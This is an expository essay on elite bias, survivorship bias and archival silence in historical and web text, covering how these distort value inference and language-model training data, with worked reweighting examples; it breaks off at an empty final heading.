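# Correcting elite and survivorship bias when learning human values from text

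## Inferring values from a record most people never wrote

Value inference means estimating what people held to be good, right or important from evidence such as their writings or conduct. Historians have always done it, and psychologists have more recently begun using computers to do it. Anyone who trains a language model on human writing also does a version of it, intentionally or not.

A corpus is the body of text from which someone infers values or on which they train a model. The target population is the people whose values they want to know, whether or not those people left any text. The corpus rarely represents the target population, because for most of history most adults could not write, and most of what the others wrote has been lost. An estimate that treats the corpus as a fair sample can therefore be badly wrong even when the reader has understood every document.

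### Reading values off text

Historical psychology is the study of mind and behaviour through historical records and artefacts. As Atari points out in *The Why and How of Historical Psychology*, the dead cannot fill in questionnaires or come to the laboratory. Researchers instead score the texts they left.

The simplest technique is to list words that stand for a trait and measure how often they occur in each decade. Atari cites Patricia Greenfield, who counted words for individualism and collectivism in two centuries of American English books and found that individualism rose as the urban population grew and the rural population shrank. Word counts are quick to make and anyone can check them, but they can easily mislead because words change meaning and the mix of books in a collection changes. For example, "analysis" is common in academic prose, so a collection that adds more academic books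 will seem to show that people became more rational. Some researchers therefore have people label a sample of passages for the trait, then train a program to label the rest in the same way.

Another technique compares whole passages with items from a modern psychological questionnaire. A passage close in meaning to "I accept the decisions made by my group" gets a high score for collectivism, even if it shares no words with that sentence.

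A newer approach is to train a language model only on text from before a chosen date and then question it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes the hope that a model trained on a past society's letters, fiction and scholarship might approximate how its members thought. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had Talkie, a model trained on English text published before 1930, judge morally contested situations as good, bad or neither. They studied how an encounter with Talkie changes the views of people living now, and they say that it does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

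### One scoring method, step by step

The questionnaire method is easiest to follow from start to finish in *Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents a five-step version for classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholarship and government for some two thousand years.

1. Choose a questionnaire that psychologists already use for the trait.
2. Turn each item into classical Chinese. Chen and colleagues did not translate. They used a program that finds genuine old quotations close in meaning to the English sentence, threw out by hand the ones that missed the point, and kept the closest match.
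3. Run each item through a language model that converts a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Convert each historical passage into a vector in the same way.
5. Measure how closely the passage's vector points in the same direction as each item's vector, and average the results over all the items.

The last step measures cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose the model produced only two numbers per sentence, and a questionnaire item had the vector (3, 4). A passage at (4, 3) points in nearly the same direction, and its similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) has a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Real vectors have hundreds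 of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Ordinary language models did this poorly for classical Chinese, so Chen and colleagues trained theirs further. They had no passages that experts had labelled for psychological content, so they used titles instead. Old compilers had grouped texts under headings such as "filial piety and fraternal duty" or "sense of shame", and the team collected 21,539 paragraphs from 667 such articles and chapters. Training moved the vectors of paragraphs with similar titles closer together and those of paragraphs with dissimilar titles further apart. As the team acknowledges, titles are a rough substitute for expert labels, since a paragraph can stray from the topic in its title.

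The best version assigned questionnaire items to the right scale 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the then-current version of GPT-4. Scoring real paragraphs was much harder, and the best correlation with a benchmark built from the titles was 0.30.

A more convincing check used Song dynasty officials' positions on the New Policies, a divisive set of reforms that the statesman Wang Anshi pushed through in the eleventh century. Another scholar had already worked out where 137 major officials stood. Chen and colleagues scored the officials' surviving prose for traditionalism and for respect for authority, and compared the scores with those positions. Among the 56 officials with a graded measure of support for the reforms, support fell as traditionalism rose (a correlation of −0.44) and as respect for authority rose (−0.47). A cruder measure (for, neutral or against) covered 108 officials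 and gave correlations of −0.28 and −0.31.

These correlations are moderate and in the direction that theory predicts, and the political positions come from outside the scoring method. The scores therefore seem to pick up something real about the people who wrote the texts. But everyone in the test was a major official. A score that separates conservative officials from reforming ones gives no information about the farmers who lived under the same reforms. The team acknowledges that such measurements may describe the class that wrote the documents and not most people alive at the time.

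### What can be wrong with the record

Elite bias is the skew that arises because wealthy, educated and powerful people produced far more text per person than everyone else. Muthukrishna, Henrich and Slingerland (2021) write that the subjects of texts from ancient societies are often all educated elites, and in many societies all men. For example, officials argued about the Song reforms in essays that survive, while farmers who could not write left no written account of their views.

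Survivorship bias arises after the writing, because researchers can study only what somebody kept, and what people kept differs from what they lost. Two equally wealthy merchants might write the same number of letters. One founds a firm that lasts two centuries and stores its letter-books. The other goes bankrupt, and his creditors sell his papers as scrap. A later reader who wants to know what merchants thought about risk will find only the letters of the one whose risks paid off. Elite bias doesn't explain this gap, because the two men had the same standing and wrote the same amount.

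Archival silence is the absence from the record of people, events or views that existed. Elite bias and survivorship bias can both produce it, and so can a clerk's decisions about what is worth writing down. The Ottoman court registers analysed in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari, 2026) contain many deeds by which owners freed enslaved people. In one, a man named Mehmed Çelebi declares that he has freed Ruhsâni, an enslaved woman of Russian origin. The entry, as Mutaf and colleagues report it, includes his declaration, her name and origin, and the court's recognition of her new status, but nothing about what she thought or valued.

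People on record did not always say what they thought, which is a separate problem from skew in who wrote and gaps in what survives. The same deed illustrates it. According to the deed, Mehmed Çelebi freed Ruhsâni for the sake of God and divine approval. That may have been his reason, but court scribes worked with set phrases, and an owner with quite different reasons could have ended up with the same wording. When Mutaf and colleagues applied the questionnaire method to 54,670 records from Istanbul courts between 1513 and 1911, the ten records with the highest scores for individualism all concerned the freeing of slaves, and such deeds also dominated the top scores for honour. The researchers caution that the honour scores may reflect formulaic language about status, freedom and pious motives more than honour as Ottomans understood it. They ask readers to treat all the scores as properties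 of recorded legal discourse, not as estimates of what the population was like.

Fear, flattery and good manners have the same effect as scribal formula, and so does an interview in which one party has power over the other. Finding more documents does not help with any of these. More deeds in the same form, for example, would repeat the same pious phrase.

Measurement errors are a separate problem from missing people. Better models and better-trained readers can reduce these errors, but they cannot add anyone to the corpus. The three experts who labelled Ottoman records for Mutaf and colleagues agreed on collectivism only 55% of the time. One found it in 205 of 440 records, the others in 29 and 73. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) finds that a recent language model's labels for emotion and irony often differ from human labels on paragraphs from seventeenth-century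 English books. In a related exercise, a strong classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the text became more archaic.

### An example with 1,000 adults

To illustrate the size of the problem, we can imagine a district with 1,000 adults: 50 landowners, 250 literate tradespeople, and 700 labourers who cannot write. We want to know how many of them approve of a norm, such as tenants deferring to their landlord. Suppose 80% of landowners approve, as do 50% of tradespeople and 20% of labourers. Centuries later, text survives from 40 of the landowners, 10 of the tradespeople and none of the labourers. We assume for now that these 50 writers are typical of their own groups and wrote what they believed.

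| Group | Adults | Share who approve | Number who approve | Adults whose text survives | Of these, number who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 50 | 80% | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Literate tradespeople | 250 | 50% | 125 | 10 | 5 |
| Labourers | 700 | 20% | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30.5% | 305 | 50 | 37 |

True approval in the district is 305 out of 1,000, or 30.5%. A researcher who simply counts the surviving authors finds 37 approving out of 50, or 74%, so a minority view looks like a consensus.

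The 43.5-point error comes from who left surviving text, not from the small sample. If the district were a hundred times larger and text survived in the same proportions, there would be 5,000 authors to count and the estimate would still be 74%. Reading every text perfectly would not change the estimate either.

If text from all 300 landowners and tradespeople had survived, the record would show 165 of them approving, or 55%. The absence of the labourers therefore accounts for 24.5 points of the error, and the underrepresentation of tradespeople accounts for the other 19. These figures are not enough to tell whether the tradespeople wrote less than the landowners or their heirs threw more away. Real archives usually have the same problem, because elite bias and survivorship bias leave the same gaps in them.

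The 700 labourers are an archival silence, and the 50 surviving texts may give no hint that only a fifth of the labourers approved of the norm. The count changes again if some authors did not write what they believed. Eight of the 40 landowners whose texts survive disapproved of the norm. If four of them praised it anyway, because people of their rank were supposed to, the count of approving texts rises to 41 out of 50, or 82%, though nobody's opinion has changed.

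The table also includes the true shares, which no historian would have in a real case. They would have only the 50 texts and, with luck, a tax list or census that gives the size of each group.

### Why historians met the problem first

Historians have worked on this difficulty for generations, most directly in history from below, which studies the past through ordinary people and their actions rather than through rulers and statesmen. Frasch and Leclair, in *Écrire l'histoire des luttes en Grande-Bretagne*, trace its British branch to nineteenth-century popular and labour history and to the communist historians of the 1930s and 1940s. In its best-known statement, *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson wanted to rescue the hand-loom weavers, artisans and machine-breakers of the Industrial Revolution from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He complained that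 historians had searched the period for forerunners of their own causes, and so remembered the people whose hopes came true and forgot the losers. Historians can make this kind of selection even when the documents survive, through their choice of what to read.

The movement also widened the range of evidence. Frasch and Leclair recount that in 1964 the historian George Rudé urged colleagues to use police and court files and the registers of prisons, hospitals and poor relief, because these offered glimpses of people who seldom left memoirs, letters or pamphlets.

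This work also carried a risk, because some of the early examples responded to a political appeal. In 1935 the communist leader Georgi Dimitrov asked intellectuals close to the party to rewrite their national histories to reveal a democratic tradition leading up to the workers' movement. Frasch and Leclair judge that such directives invited distortion but also brought new attention to popular movements. Anyone filling in 700 blank entries could be tempted to use the opinions they would like labourers to have held.

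Builders of AI systems that learn values from text now have the same problem, because training adjusts a language model, passage by passage, to predict its corpus. Other things being equal, an author with a thousand pages in the corpus has a thousand times the influence of an author with one page, and a person with none has no direct influence. Few labourers wrote any of the books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law that, according to Yakura and colleagues, make up Talkie's training text.

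Some corpus builders leave the skew in on purpose. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a nineteenth-century corpus of 16 billion words in which "he", "him" and "his" occur 218 million times and "she" and "her" 43.7 million times, a ratio of about five to one. The project keeps the imbalance on the grounds that correcting it would replace a record of inequality with present-day values. That is a reasonable choice for a study of Victorian print culture. It becomes a serious problem when someone treats the answers of a model trained on the corpus as evidence of what Victorians valued, because about half of Victorians were women.

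## How people drop out between speech and training data

Suppose a woman who worked in a Lancashire cotton mill argued at a public meeting in 1860 that mill owners owed their old workers a living. A language model can learn from her argument today only if a reporter wrote it down, an editor printed it, and a library kept and catalogued the newspaper. A company then had to scan the page, software had to turn the scan into readable text, and an AI developer's filter had to let that text through. At most of these stages, an argument's chance of getting through depends on who made it.

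### Who drops out at each stage

Most speech leaves no trace, and a person who cannot write depends on somebody else to record her words. A reporter at a meeting might give the chairman's speech in full and add only that a female mill hand also spoke. A later reader would know that she had an opinion but not what it was. Trouillot (1995) argues in *Silencing the Past* that every record involves such omissions, because noting some things means leaving out others.

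Printing costs money, so publishers need buyers and advertisers. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *Whose news?* (2025) that Victorian newspapers had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of people with property. Only a few targeted working-class readers, although the working class made up most of the population.

A library that receives every newspaper by law will probably keep the mill worker's local one. Private letters are less likely to survive. People who moved often or died poor are the most likely to have their papers lost, like the bankrupt merchant in the previous section.

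People rarely use, or pay to scan, a document that no catalogue describes. In the British case, newspapers with no stated politics often had only minimal catalogue entries, and they were also less likely to reach the digital collection. Catalogue entries can also leave people out. The Dembos papers, which scribes wrote for African rulers in Angola, are now in Lisbon. They contain Kimbundu as well as Portuguese, but the catalogue lists only Portuguese, so a search for Kimbundu will miss them.

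Libraries have often paid for scanning through partnerships with companies that choose titles with customers in mind. Many libraries scanned from existing microfilm because it was cheaper than scanning paper, so what went online depended on what someone had chosen to microfilm decades earlier. Beelen and colleagues estimate that by 2021, about a fifth of the newspaper titles once printed in Britain had digital copies.

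Optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text, makes more mistakes on some newspapers than on others. Beelen and colleagues listed the words that most distinguished each political type of newspaper from the rest. Transcription errors made up 42.5% of the Liberal list, 13% of the Neutral list and 1.5% of the Conservative list. The figure was 38% for papers costing a penny or less and under 1% for more expensive papers. The researchers suspect poor-quality paper but have not established the cause. These percentages cover only the distinctive words, so most of a Liberal paper may still be readable. But a search for a word misses every garbled copy of it, so a historian is less likely to find the mill worker's speech if a penny paper reported it than if a more expensive one did.

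Developers then choose which available text to train on, and many use an automatic filter that throws most of it away. Even a model trained only on old text, such as Talkie, can learn only from text that got through the earlier stages.

### Trouillot's four moments

Trouillot names four moments at which silences enter history. He was writing about historians, but the moments also fit the path from speech to training data fairly well.

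| Trouillot's moment | What people make | Stages on the way to a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Fact creation | Sources | Writing down, printing |
| Fact assembly | Archives | Keeping, cataloguing, digitising |
| Fact retrieval | Narratives | Transcribing, filtering |
| Retrospective significance | History "in the final instance" | Deciding which texts and tests define good data |

Transcribing could also go under assembly, but it is under retrieval here because it determines what a search can find. Trouillot warns that the moments overlap in real time and that he does not mean them to describe realistically how anyone produces a particular history. The last moment also affects the earlier ones. Once people agree that an author matters, libraries scan that author's books first, and developers may use those books as their model of good writing.

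The moments are worth separating because, as Trouillot says, not all silences can be addressed in the same way. His book gives three examples. The first is a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and whom later writers forgot. The evidence about him was already in the material Trouillot studied, and rearranging it was enough to tell his story. The Haitian Revolution as a whole was harder to address. Trouillot argues that it was unthinkable to people at the time, so the sources themselves treat it as insignificant. He had no new facts to add, so he compared the climate of opinion of the time with what historians later wrote. Sources and accounts of Columbus were plentiful, but apparent agreement about his importance hid a long history of conflict over him.

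Scanning more documents would therefore fill only some of the gaps in the text used to infer values. It would help with the colonel if the papers about him were unscanned in an archive, but it would do little about the revolution, because more documents by the same kind of author would probably have the same blind spot.

### How the losses multiply

The stages come one after another, so their effects multiply. A group's chance of appearing in the corpus is the chance that a member writes a text, times the chance that somebody keeps it, times the chance that somebody digitises it once a library has it.

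Suppose that in the district of 1,000 adults from the previous section, every landowner writes, 80% of them have their text kept, and a library digitises all of the kept text. A landowner's chance of being in the corpus is then 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Suppose also that 40% of tradespeople write, 20% of those who write have their text kept, and a library digitises half of the kept text. A tradesperson's chance is then 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04. The landowner is 20 times as likely to be in the corpus, although the gap at any single stage is at most four to one.

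The next table shows how many people are left after each stage and what share of them approve of tenants deferring to their landlord. As before, the calculation assumes that those who remain are typical of their own group.

| Stage | Landowners | Tradespeople | Labourers | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 250 | 700 | 30.5% |
| Wrote something | 50 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Text kept | 40 | 20 | 0 | 70% |
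| Text digitised | 40 | 10 | 0 | 74% |

The largest jump comes at the first stage, before any archivist or engineer is involved. If the library scanned every text it held, the estimate would fall from 74% to 70%, still 39.5 points too high. The labourers would still be missing, because people with no chance of getting through one stage can't reach the training data, whatever their chances at the other stages.

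These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for most real archives. But researchers can measure a single stage if they have a surviving list of what existed before it.

### Checking a newspaper archive against old directories

Beelen and colleagues used a Victorian press directory to see what was missing from the British Newspaper Archive. The archive, run by the family-history company Findmypast with the British Library, holds more than 92 million scanned pages. The 2021 version they studied had about 1,600 titles and 150 billion words. They compared it with Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers that first came out in 1846 and appeared every year from 1856. The directory gave each paper's price, place and declared politics. The team calls the comparison an "Environmental Scan" and uses it to look for three kinds of bias.

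Bias-as-missingness is the share of the press that nobody has digitised. The digitised share fell almost continuously from about 1860, because the number of newspapers grew faster than the number scanned. It was lower for London papers than for provincial ones. These shares are based on titles, not issues or readers, so a paper with a tiny circulation counts as much as a popular one.

Bias-as-divergence is the difference between the make-up of the digitised titles and the make-up the researcher thinks they should have. For nearly the whole period, Liberal papers made up roughly 10% more of the digitised titles than of the press in the directories. Conservative papers were also over-represented, but by less. Neutral and Independent papers were under-represented, generally by around five percentage points. Together these two non-party groups made up a third of titles from 1860 and were the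 largest grouping by the 1890s. A reader relying on the scans would therefore think the Victorian press was more partisan than it was.

The skew also changed with each phase of scanning. JISC, a British education body, led the first projects, which scanned about two million pages between 2004 and 2009. The publisher Gale led the next phase, followed by Findmypast. The team put the titles in approximate order of digitisation and found that the early batches had too many Conservative papers, then too many Liberal ones, and largely lacked Neutral papers. The share of Neutral papers rose steeply after about a third of the titles, which the team links to a shift from serving academics to serving people interested in local and family history. The overall skew shrank as the collection grew, but on one measure the improvement slowed after about 550 titles. The JISC and Gale collections are still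 available as separate datasets, so two researchers who each report using digitised Victorian newspapers may have used collections with quite different political mixes.

To put a number on divergence, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of proportions, p and q, with their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a collection is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative, and the researcher thinks it should be half and half. The average of the two is 30% Liberal and 70% Conservative, and the divergence is about 0.15.

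The calculation is simple, but someone has to choose q. Beelen and colleagues tried three versions. Under proportional representation, the target is the mix in the directories. That seems fair until one remembers how few papers spoke for the working class, since a collection with no Radical papers at all could still look almost unbiased. Under equal representation, every political label gets the same share, which can inflate a tiny group enormously. The "reweighted" version is a compromise. If c is the number of papers with a given label, N is the total number and k is a penalty that the researcher sets, each label gets the score

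c / (N + k × c)

and the scores are then scaled to add up to 1. Take 100 papers, of which 90 are mainstream and 10 are Radical. With k = 0 the target stays at 90% and 10%. With k = 10 the scores are 90/1,000 and 10/200, so the target becomes 64% and 36%. The larger k gets, the closer the target comes to equal shares.

Measured proportionally, the archive shows no overall bias against Radical papers (a category that includes Labour, socialist and Chartist titles), but it has too few of them when measured against the reweighted target. That shortage shrank between the 1850s and the 1870s and then grew again, although the team cautions that the numbers are small. Researchers can't determine from the data what k should be. The team uses the reweighted target only for diagnosis, but suggests that it could also guide what to scan next.

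Bias-as-partisanship is the slant in what the papers printed. The team looked for words that were much more common in one political group of papers than in the others within the same year, and ranked highest those that stayed distinctive over many years and repeated samples. Conservative papers stood out for words such as "gentry", "earl" and "diocese", and Liberal papers for "people", "miners", "chapel" and "temperance". The skew in titles therefore matters for studying values. If a library scans more Liberal papers, "temperance" will probably become more frequent in the archive without any change in attitudes to drink, just as "analysis" becomes more frequent when a collection adds academic books. The method also ignores context, so a word that both sides used equally often but with different meanings would not appear on either list.

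The directories are also incomplete. Several suffragette papers are in the British Newspaper Archive today, but Mitchell did not list them as newspapers. If nobody had scanned them, the comparison would not have shown that they were missing. Publishers also used their entries to exaggerate their papers' age and area of circulation. Researchers can use such a list to measure losses after printing, but only for the papers its compiler thought worth listing.

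Beelen and colleagues conclude that their method is for understanding a collection, not correcting it, and they consider the search for an ideal unbiased sample futile. That seems right for the archive as a whole, because the transcription errors are distributed so unevenly. But the comparison gives the relative size of each political group, which a partial correction would need.

### What quality filters let through

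Web writing goes through fewer stages because it is already digital, and most of the loss happens when developers filter it. They usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, repeated boilerplate and abuse. They have good reasons to remove some of it, but the difficulty is in how they define quality.

An early and influential definition of quality came with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. The more a document resembles the first group, the higher its quality score. They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched 968 of the schools to data about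 their areas.

Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places got higher scores. With other factors held constant, an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than an entirely urban one. Doubling local home values raised the average by 1 point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Each effect is modest, and together the factors explain only about 14% of the variation between schools. But most of the effects favor advantaged places, and a poor rural area tends to have several of the disadvantages at once.

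The scores did not match other measures of quality very well. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. In student opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which is unfortunate for value inference because people often say what they care about in the first person.

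More recent filters work differently but have related problems. FineWeb-Edu is a widely used collection of educational web pages. Its builders had a language model score 450,000 web documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller model to imitate those scores, and kept documents that got at least 3. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a model trained partly on this collection, the threshold removed about 92% of the original dataset.

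*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested how much such scores depend on style. When the researchers rewrote 100,000 documents in Wikipedia's style, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The average rose more on two similar filters, from 1.17 to 1.60 on one of them. Most documents would still score below 3, but style could decide whether a document near that threshold passes. The mill worker's argument would be more likely to pass if an encyclopedist summarised it than if she made it in her own words.

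In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, than the English associated with white Americans. About 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb were in African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from FineWeb, the share was roughly thirty times smaller, at 0.0009%.

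A cruder filter had a similar effect on C4, another web collection. Its builders deleted every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. According to Deas and colleagues, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language. The list also removed many offensive texts, as its makers intended.

These percentages are rough. The program that identified the documents was trained on Twitter posts, and when native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found no features of the variety in more than half of the texts. Some were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did have the features, the checkers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style in their advertising. So a group can seem to be present in a corpus when other people wrote much of the text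 attributed to it.

Filters against harmful content have a similar side effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also worsened the under-representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

Other people drop out before anyone scores their writing, when software sorts documents by language. *AboutMe* (2024), which used self-descriptions from personal and company websites, found that common language detectors can miss English pages from countries where English is not the main language, especially in Asia, even when comparing pages of similar length and topic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this combines with a filter that discards text a small model predicts poorly.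 If the small model was trained on Wikipedia, or on very little text in the language, it will predict unfamiliar dialects poorly, and the filter will remove them along with the real noise.

Developers keep filtering because it works by the standards they use. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested whether strict filtering still helps in German, which has less available text than English. Models trained for several passes over a small, carefully selected set beat models trained for one pass over a larger, less filtered set, and they were still improving after seven passes. Repetition also gives more influence to the people whose text passes the filter, since a model learns more from a page it sees seven times than from one it sees once. Deas and colleagues add that the tests developers use to judge models are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer who filters it out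 will probably see no drop in scores.

Some text is now also being lost because many website owners have begun telling web crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that over 20% of the text in FineWeb-Edu collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. The average educational score of new web text did not fall, but that score measures only the documents that remain, so it cannot be used to tell whose writing is missing.

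These studies measure places, topics, dialects and social groups rather than measuring values directly, so they don't by themselves show that a model trained on the filtered text has learned different values. They do show that filtering is one more factor in the multiplication. If a filter passed all of the text by the district's landowners and half of the text by its tradespeople, the gap between them would double from 20:1 to 40:1.

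### What documentation can and cannot repair

In 2020 the AI researchers Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru proposed that people who build training sets should learn from archives, which have long had explicit rules about what to collect, instead of taking whatever is on the web. Others have suggested adding a standard form to each dataset, such as a "datasheet", "data statement" or "nutrition label", so that users can see where the data came from and whom it represents.

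Archivists call the central idea provenance, which means interpreting a record in light of who made it and why. They keep each creator's papers together, in the order the creator left them. A web collection that mixes billions of separate pages does the opposite. Many archivists now also extend a record's provenance to the people who kept it, the people it describes and the society it came from. A full account of the provenance of the Ottoman deed in which Mehmed Çelebi freed Ruhsâni would therefore include the scribe, the court and Ruhsâni, as well as the owner whose declaration it records.

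Work on provenance in AI has concentrated more on licences and copyright than on the people behind a text. Knowing who owns a text helps developers avoid lawsuits, but researchers cannot tell from it whether the author was rich or poor, or who else was present. Archivists also object that filling in a form is not enough. Someone with training has to interpret the sources and keep the description up to date, and developers would have to pay for that work.

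Archives are an imperfect model for data collection. Gururangan and colleagues accept the case for more careful collection but point out that archives have their own biases, and have favoured the voices of colonisers over those of the colonised. Good records of how an archive was assembled would make this bias easier to see but would not supply the missing testimony.

Documentation also cannot show whether someone wanted to be included. A diarist who burned her diary and a website owner who blocks crawlers may both have left a gap on purpose. Treating every gap as an error to fix would override that choice.

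With perfect documentation and a census, researchers could prove that the 74% estimate for the district of 1,000 adults rests on a badly skewed sample, but they could not tell from these what any of the labourers thought.

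## Reweighting the voices that survive

The census that exposes the skew in the district's 50 surviving authors also makes a partial correction possible. Pollsters have the same problem when too many pensioners and too few students answer the phone. They deal with it by reweighting, which means counting under-represented groups more heavily so that the sample's make-up matches the target population's. Each member of a group gets the weight

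weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

A group that makes up 30% of the population and 10% of the sample gets a weight of 3, so each sampled member counts as three people.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification is the most direct use of this formula. The researcher divides the population into groups, looks up the size of each group in a census or tax list, calculates the weights and takes a weighted average of the answers.

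The formula applies to people, but a corpus consists of pages, so the researcher first has to count each author once. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) shows how to do something similar on Twitter, where a random sample of posts would come mostly from the busiest accounts. The researchers drew 10,000 accounts from about 4.3 million, and the more often an account posted, the less likely they were to pick it. This gave them roughly a random sample of active English-speaking accounts. This method removes the advantage of prolific writers but can't include people who never had an account.

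In the district, text survives from two groups, the landowners and the tradespeople, who together number 300.

| Group | Share of the 300 | Share of the 50 authors | Weight | Authors who approve | Approvals after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 16.7% | 80% | 0.21 | 32 | 6.7 |
| Tradespeople | 83.3% | 20% | 4.17 | 5 | 20.8 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 37 | 27.5 |

The weighted figure is 27.5 out of 50, or 55%. This matches the actual approval rate among the 300 landowners and tradespeople, which the unweighted 74% overstates. But approval in the whole district is 30.5%. Labourers make up 70% of the district and 0% of the sample, so their weight would be 0.7 divided by zero, and there is no labourer's text to apply it to. An analyst who reports 55% for the district has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that labourers approved at the same rate as everyone else.

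Machine-learning researchers reach the same weights by another route. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, start from each person's chance of entering the sample:

weight = overall chance of entering the sample / this person's chance of entering it

Text survives from 50 of the 300, so the overall chance of survival is 1/6. A landowner's chance is 0.8 and a tradesperson's is 0.04, as calculated in the previous section. Dividing 1/6 by these gives weights of 0.21 and 4.17 again. This version is useful when a researcher knows the rate of loss but not the size of the groups.

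It also shows how to reweight a model's training by multiplying the model's error on each passage by the weight of the passage's author. In the district, this has about the same effect as showing the model each tradesperson's page 20 times for each time it sees a landowner's. Cortes and colleagues prove that with exact weights, the model's average weighted error on the skewed sample equals, in expectation, its error on the whole population. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights.

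Reweighting can also match a sample to a population of texts instead of people. To find out how much of the web was written or edited by AI, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reweighted a sample of web pages to match the make-up of each web crawl. A historian could likewise use the Victorian press directories to weight Neutral newspapers by their share of the press. Neither correction would make the pages representative of the public.

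### Raking

Old censuses often give the number of people in each class and the number in each place, but not the number in each combination of the two. Raking reweights a sample using only the separate totals. The researcher scales the sample to match the class totals, then scales the result to match the place totals. The second step disturbs the class totals, so the researcher repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

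Suppose half of the 300 landowners and tradespeople live in the town and half in the country. The surviving authors are 10 landowners from the town, 30 from the country, 8 tradespeople from the town and 2 from the country.

| Step | Landowners, town | Landowners, country | Tradespeople, town | Tradespeople, country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving authors | 10 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Scale to 50 landowners and 250 tradespeople | 12.5 | 37.5 | 200 | 50 |
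| Scale to 150 in town and 150 in country | 8.8 | 64.3 | 141.2 | 85.7 |
| Scale to class totals again | 6.0 | 44.0 | 155.6 | 94.4 |
| After many rounds | 5.1 | 44.9 | 144.9 | 105.1 |

The totals now match, but two country tradespeople represent 105 people. If either of them had held the opposite opinion, the estimate for the 300 would change by 17.5 percentage points.

Matching the totals for each trait also doesn't guarantee that the combinations of traits are right. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scored seven rounds of a global survey about AI on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sample has the same make-up as the world population. The average score was 0.99 for gender alone but only 0.34 for country, gender and age combined. Some of the shortfall was inevitable, since even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score about 0.79.

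Reweighting went more smoothly in a recent test on synthetic data. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) examined a million fictional Korean profiles released by Nvidia. All 204 combinations of sex, age group and province had at least one profile, so both post-stratification and raking were possible, and neither produced extreme weights. The profiles were already close to the official figures. No subgroup's share differed from the April 2026 population register by more than 1.81 percentage points, or from the 2024 census of Korean nationals by more than 0.56 points, so part of the apparent error depended on the choice of official statistics.

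This was a test of who is in the dataset, and Song and Hong stress that it does not show whether the profiles would answer questions as real Koreans do. They also cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Weighting by a set of characteristics helps only to the extent that they explain the opinion being measured. Historians often have to weight by whatever characteristics a tax collector recorded, which may have little to do with the value they want to study.

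### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes an estimate noisier because it depends more heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed this cost as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the two-group example, the weights of the 50 authors add up to 50, and the squared weights add up to about 175. The effective sample size is therefore 50²/175, or about 14, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 14 people chosen at random from the 300.

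The ten tradespeople account for 99% of the sum of squared weights. Hadfield and Konya point out that having too few people from a group reduces precision far more than having too many, because doubling a group's weight quadruples its contribution to that sum. Researchers often cap large weights for this reason. Capping the tradespeople's weight at 2 would raise the effective sample size to 19, but it would also move the estimate from the correct 55% to 59%.

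The effective sample size is easy to misread when a whole group is missing. Hadfield and Konya calculate it only over the groups that are present, and the figure of 14 likewise leaves out the labourers. It measures only how noisy the 55% is as an estimate for landowners and tradespeople.

### When reweighting gives the right answer

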